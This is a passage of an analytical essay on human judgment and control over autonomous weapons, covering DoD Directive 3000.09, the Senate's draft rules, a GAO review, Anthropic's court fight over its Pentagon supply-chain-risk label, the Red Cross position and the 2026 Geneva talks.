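The directive's central sentence requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve a particular attack. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, the kind of target, the area and the time.

The word "appropriate" lets one standard cover very different weapons. A sailor defending against a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each shot, but a crew attacking a building may have hours to decide. A rule requiring approval for every shot would forbid the automatic mode of Phalanx, and Horowitz says about 40 armed forces have used weapons of that general kind since the early 1980s.

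A standard this flexible is also hard to violate. The commander in the example exercised judgment about a field, although nobody did so about the clinic. Whether that was appropriate depends on how often enemy crews move their radars and how long he let the munition search, and the directive gives no figure for either.

Horowitz thinks the law of war and separate Pentagon guidance on the use of force keep people in these decisions, rather than Directive 3000.09. Both hold people responsible for an attack with any weapon, even a bow and arrow. If he is right, the directive mainly governs the development and fielding of weapons, and the commander's decision to launch falls under rules that mostly don't address autonomy specifically.

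### An update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defence 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* welcomes the yearly review but argues that the update will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon.

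No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. Outsiders therefore have only the 2023 version to go by.

Commentators agree less on what an update should change. CSIS points out that the definition depends on what a weapon does, not on its physical form, so new software alone can turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous weapon. The 2023 revision already covers upgrades to existing weapons, but it would be impractical for three senior officials to meet over every code change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants an update, but a smaller one, and warns that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An earlier CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old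 Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, found the same problem with a newer phrase, "AI-enabled autonomous systems", which the Pentagon had started using without a definition.

### The Senate committee's draft

The defence secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of it into law in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the text mainly to two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and says the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

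The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail on what a weapon needs. Its operators must be able to supervise it, step in or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails. They must have enough data to monitor it. The weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

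A munition that nobody can contact would have trouble meeting these requirements. Its makers could add a radio link, but an enemy can jam it. They could also add a timer that makes the munition crash in a field, which is a fail-safe but would hardly count as supervision. Whether either change was enough would depend largely on how strictly the Pentagon read the text.

The records would help after something went wrong, as the tapes from the Vincennes did. They would help less with a mistake like the one in Minab, because even a perfect record would only have repeated the outdated database entry.

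The draft also forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. So a person would have to order the launch, but software could draw up the list of targets, the same division of work that Maven brought to conventional strikes.

The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It also assigned the Pentagon's test office to check the weapons under realistic conditions. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

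In November the House and the Senate were still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* had urged Congress in October to include strong rules, but it remains unclear whether the AI provisions will survive. The whole bill was in some doubt after Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). But the election may give the provisions a second chance, because Reed is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

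### Whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

In a review of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, examined how the Pentagon applies such principles. It surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, such as software that identifies targets or helps with tactical decisions. It compared their answers with six principles of responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo, including testing and "real-time monitoring".

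KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* says that four of the ten officials reported that their project's requirements did not match the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Most had taken at least first steps, and some projects were at an early stage.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. That could be a good sign, since a team that looks for risks will usually find some. The other four teams may have looked less hard.

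Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and the officials' answers are self-reported. The staffing figures are more reliable. The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed to clarify who oversees AI and to address the shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

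Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles are also only a memo. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth's largest plan is the Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. He announced it on 30 September, and MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that it would take about a year to create. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to choose a commander for the president to nominate, and the command until 1 October to start limited operations.

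Creating a new command of this kind requires a law. The Senate committee's draft recommends a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems, but in December the chair of the House committee signalled that the proposal could run into trouble, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* doubted the support in Congress. According to the memo, the secretary can instead delegate the powers he already has.

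The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. The command could still greatly affect how much people decide, because whoever trains the operators and writes their procedures will in practice determine how many machines each operator supervises.

### A supplier that set its own limit

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to reserve decisions for people through a contract. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, and that July they signed a $200 million contract. In September the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

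The Pentagon refused those two. In early March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work, though other parts of the federal government can still use it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

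The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials and their commanders, not a company, should decide which lawful weapons the country uses. Commanders also have to know that their software will work. If a supplier can train a model to refuse certain tasks, the model might refuse one in the middle of an operation, perhaps because the supplier and the Pentagon classify the case differently.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that the armed forces, not companies, must make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use, and that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A maker may well know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Horowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right about language models, but he considers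 the quarrel needless because, he says, the Pentagon was not using them to run autonomous weapons or talking about doing so. He also criticises the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows what it covers.

Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in her case applies only to an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, not to a company openly enforcing its contract. Lin also found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

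On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it. He wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

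On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor, that the Pentagon gave it no chance to respond before the designation, and that the panel ignored evidence of retaliation for its public statements. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the government in three earlier ones. No decision appears to have followed by early December, so the Washington ruling and Lin's both stand.

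Henderson has a good point about openness. A supplier that announces its limits before signing lets the buyer go elsewhere, whereas a saboteur hides what he does. The majority's reading treats them alike, although the Pentagon could have protected itself from an unsuitable product by not buying it.

Neither court had to decide whether the limit was wise. It has two weaknesses as a way of keeping people in charge. The Pentagon can buy from a competitor that doesn't impose the limit, so the limit works only while every good supplier imposes it. It also covers only the last steps of an attack. The Pentagon could still use Claude in Maven, and the reported limits would not have kept the school in Minab off the target list.

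### "Meaningful human control" and the Red Cross position

Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued mainly that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him isn't really in control. He also needs to understand the target and its surroundings and have time to think. By that standard, the officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name did not have meaningful control, even though he was in the loop.

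American officials prefer "judgment" to "control". A person can exercise judgment before a launch and have no further influence over the weapon, while control suggests that he keeps some influence until it strikes. Supporters of control, the stricter standard, disagree about how much is enough. If control means approving each attack, it rules out Phalanx's automatic mode. If a commander can meet the standard by setting tight limits beforehand, it may be close to a strict reading of "appropriate" judgment.

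The International Committee of the Red Cross avoids much of this argument by saying which weapons to ban and how to limit the others. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), the committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. For the rest, it proposes limits on the kinds of target, the area and the length of time, as well as an effective way to switch the weapon off.

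One of its reasons for the ban on targeting people is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier who drops his rifle and surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a machine may not recognize the gesture. The munition over the town targets a radar, which can't surrender, so the ban wouldn't cover it. It would still need strict limits and a way to deactivate it. In an earlier position, from 2021, the Red Cross also suggested using such weapons only where no civilians are present, which would rule out this attack.

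### What the states decided in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a proposal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty by 2026.

In September an expert group of the member states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The definition had long been one of the main disputes. news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that the group did not publish the text at first and that the campaign Stop Killer Robots accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International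 and Stop Killer Robots, argued that the group's report contained enough for a treaty and asked for one year of negotiations.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 states supported binding rules. Ukraine, which depends on drones more than almost any other country, supported or was open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan and said existing law was enough.

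Russia also objected to the agenda and wanted to confine the European Union and other observers to a single session at the end of the week. Its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal meetings.

The conference agreed on a compromise on 21 November but did not agree to ban anything. The member states will use 2027 and 2028 to draft a text on autonomous weapons. They will wait until it is finished to decide whether it is legally binding.

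Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat serving as chair, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that it was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2026). Both views have merit. The large military powers have agreed to write rules, rather than only discuss whether any are needed. But the opponents kept their veto over the only question on which they stand to lose anything, and they can use it again in 2028.

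Some observers therefore want supporters to negotiate outside the convention. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated that way, and the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind 100 states and still leave out many of the countries that build them.

The clinic example tests the claim that existing law is enough. The law of war requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. With no link and no camera, no one would find this out after the launch. A court could still ask whether the commander took enough care beforehand, but it would have to decide for itself how long a munition may search unsupervised, whereas a treaty could set a limit in advance.

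### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews already work under rules that change with the situation. Their commander gives one of three orders:

| Order | What the crew may shoot at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only what they have identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order |

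A commander might order "free" when no friendly aircraft are flying and "hold" when many are. Commanders could set a weapon's autonomy in the same way. On the open ocean, far from shipping lanes, a munition could search for warships on its own, but over a town a person would have to approve each attack. Ramos, the Ranger officer, accepts autonomous weapons at sea for similar reasons. This seems more sensible than one rule for every place, and it makes a particular commander responsible for the choice.

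The orders still depend on correct identification. "Weapons tight" would have let the Patriot crew in Kuwait fire at the Tornado because their software had classified it as hostile, and even "weapons hold" would have let them fire in self-defence.

They also assume that a new order can reach whoever is about to fire. A crew on "free" can switch to "tight" as soon as a radio message arrives. But the munition over the town keeps the order it had at launch, which was reasonable for an empty field. A setting can also become wrong while a munition stays over the same area, for instance if refugees start using a road that was deserted in the morning.

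The risk to civilians depends heavily on how long the weapon searches. Suppose that civilians arrive beside a radar at random, on average once in five hours, and then stay. The chance that they arrive within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/5), which is 39 per cent over Harpy's full two and a half hours but 5 per cent over 15 minutes. A time limit thus gives the commander some control without a radio link. It also makes the weapon less useful, because an enemy crew who know about the limit can wait 15 minutes before switching on their radar.

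### The same munition under each rule

| Rule | What it reserves for people | The munition over the town |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Approving the weapon, and judgment about how to use it | Allowed, if senior officials approved the weapon and the commander took care |
| Senate committee's draft | The same, with supervision and a means to intervene | Probably needs a link to its crew |
| Meaningful human control | A decision by somebody who understands the target and its surroundings | Not allowed on a strict reading; allowed on a loose one, for a short search of a small area |
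| Red Cross position | Setting the target type, area and time, and being able to switch the weapon off | Allowed only within strict limits, and under the 2021 position not at all |
| Anthropic's limit | Decisions to attack, as far as its own model is involved | No effect unless the munition uses Claude |
| Weapons tight | The order for the area, and identification as hostile | Allowed, because the radar really is hostile |
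| Geneva decision of 2026 | Nothing new before 2028 at the earliest | Existing law of war only |

The strictest rules would save the clinic by forbidding the launch. They would also forbid it on a day when the radar stayed in its field. The commander might then send a crewed aircraft or fire artillery at the field, and either could also kill people in the town.

The Senate committee's approach keeps the weapon and adds an operator who can stop it. A radio link alone would not tell the operator enough to decide when to do so. Harpy finds its target by detecting radar signals, so without a camera the operator would learn only that an enemy radar had come on, as expected.
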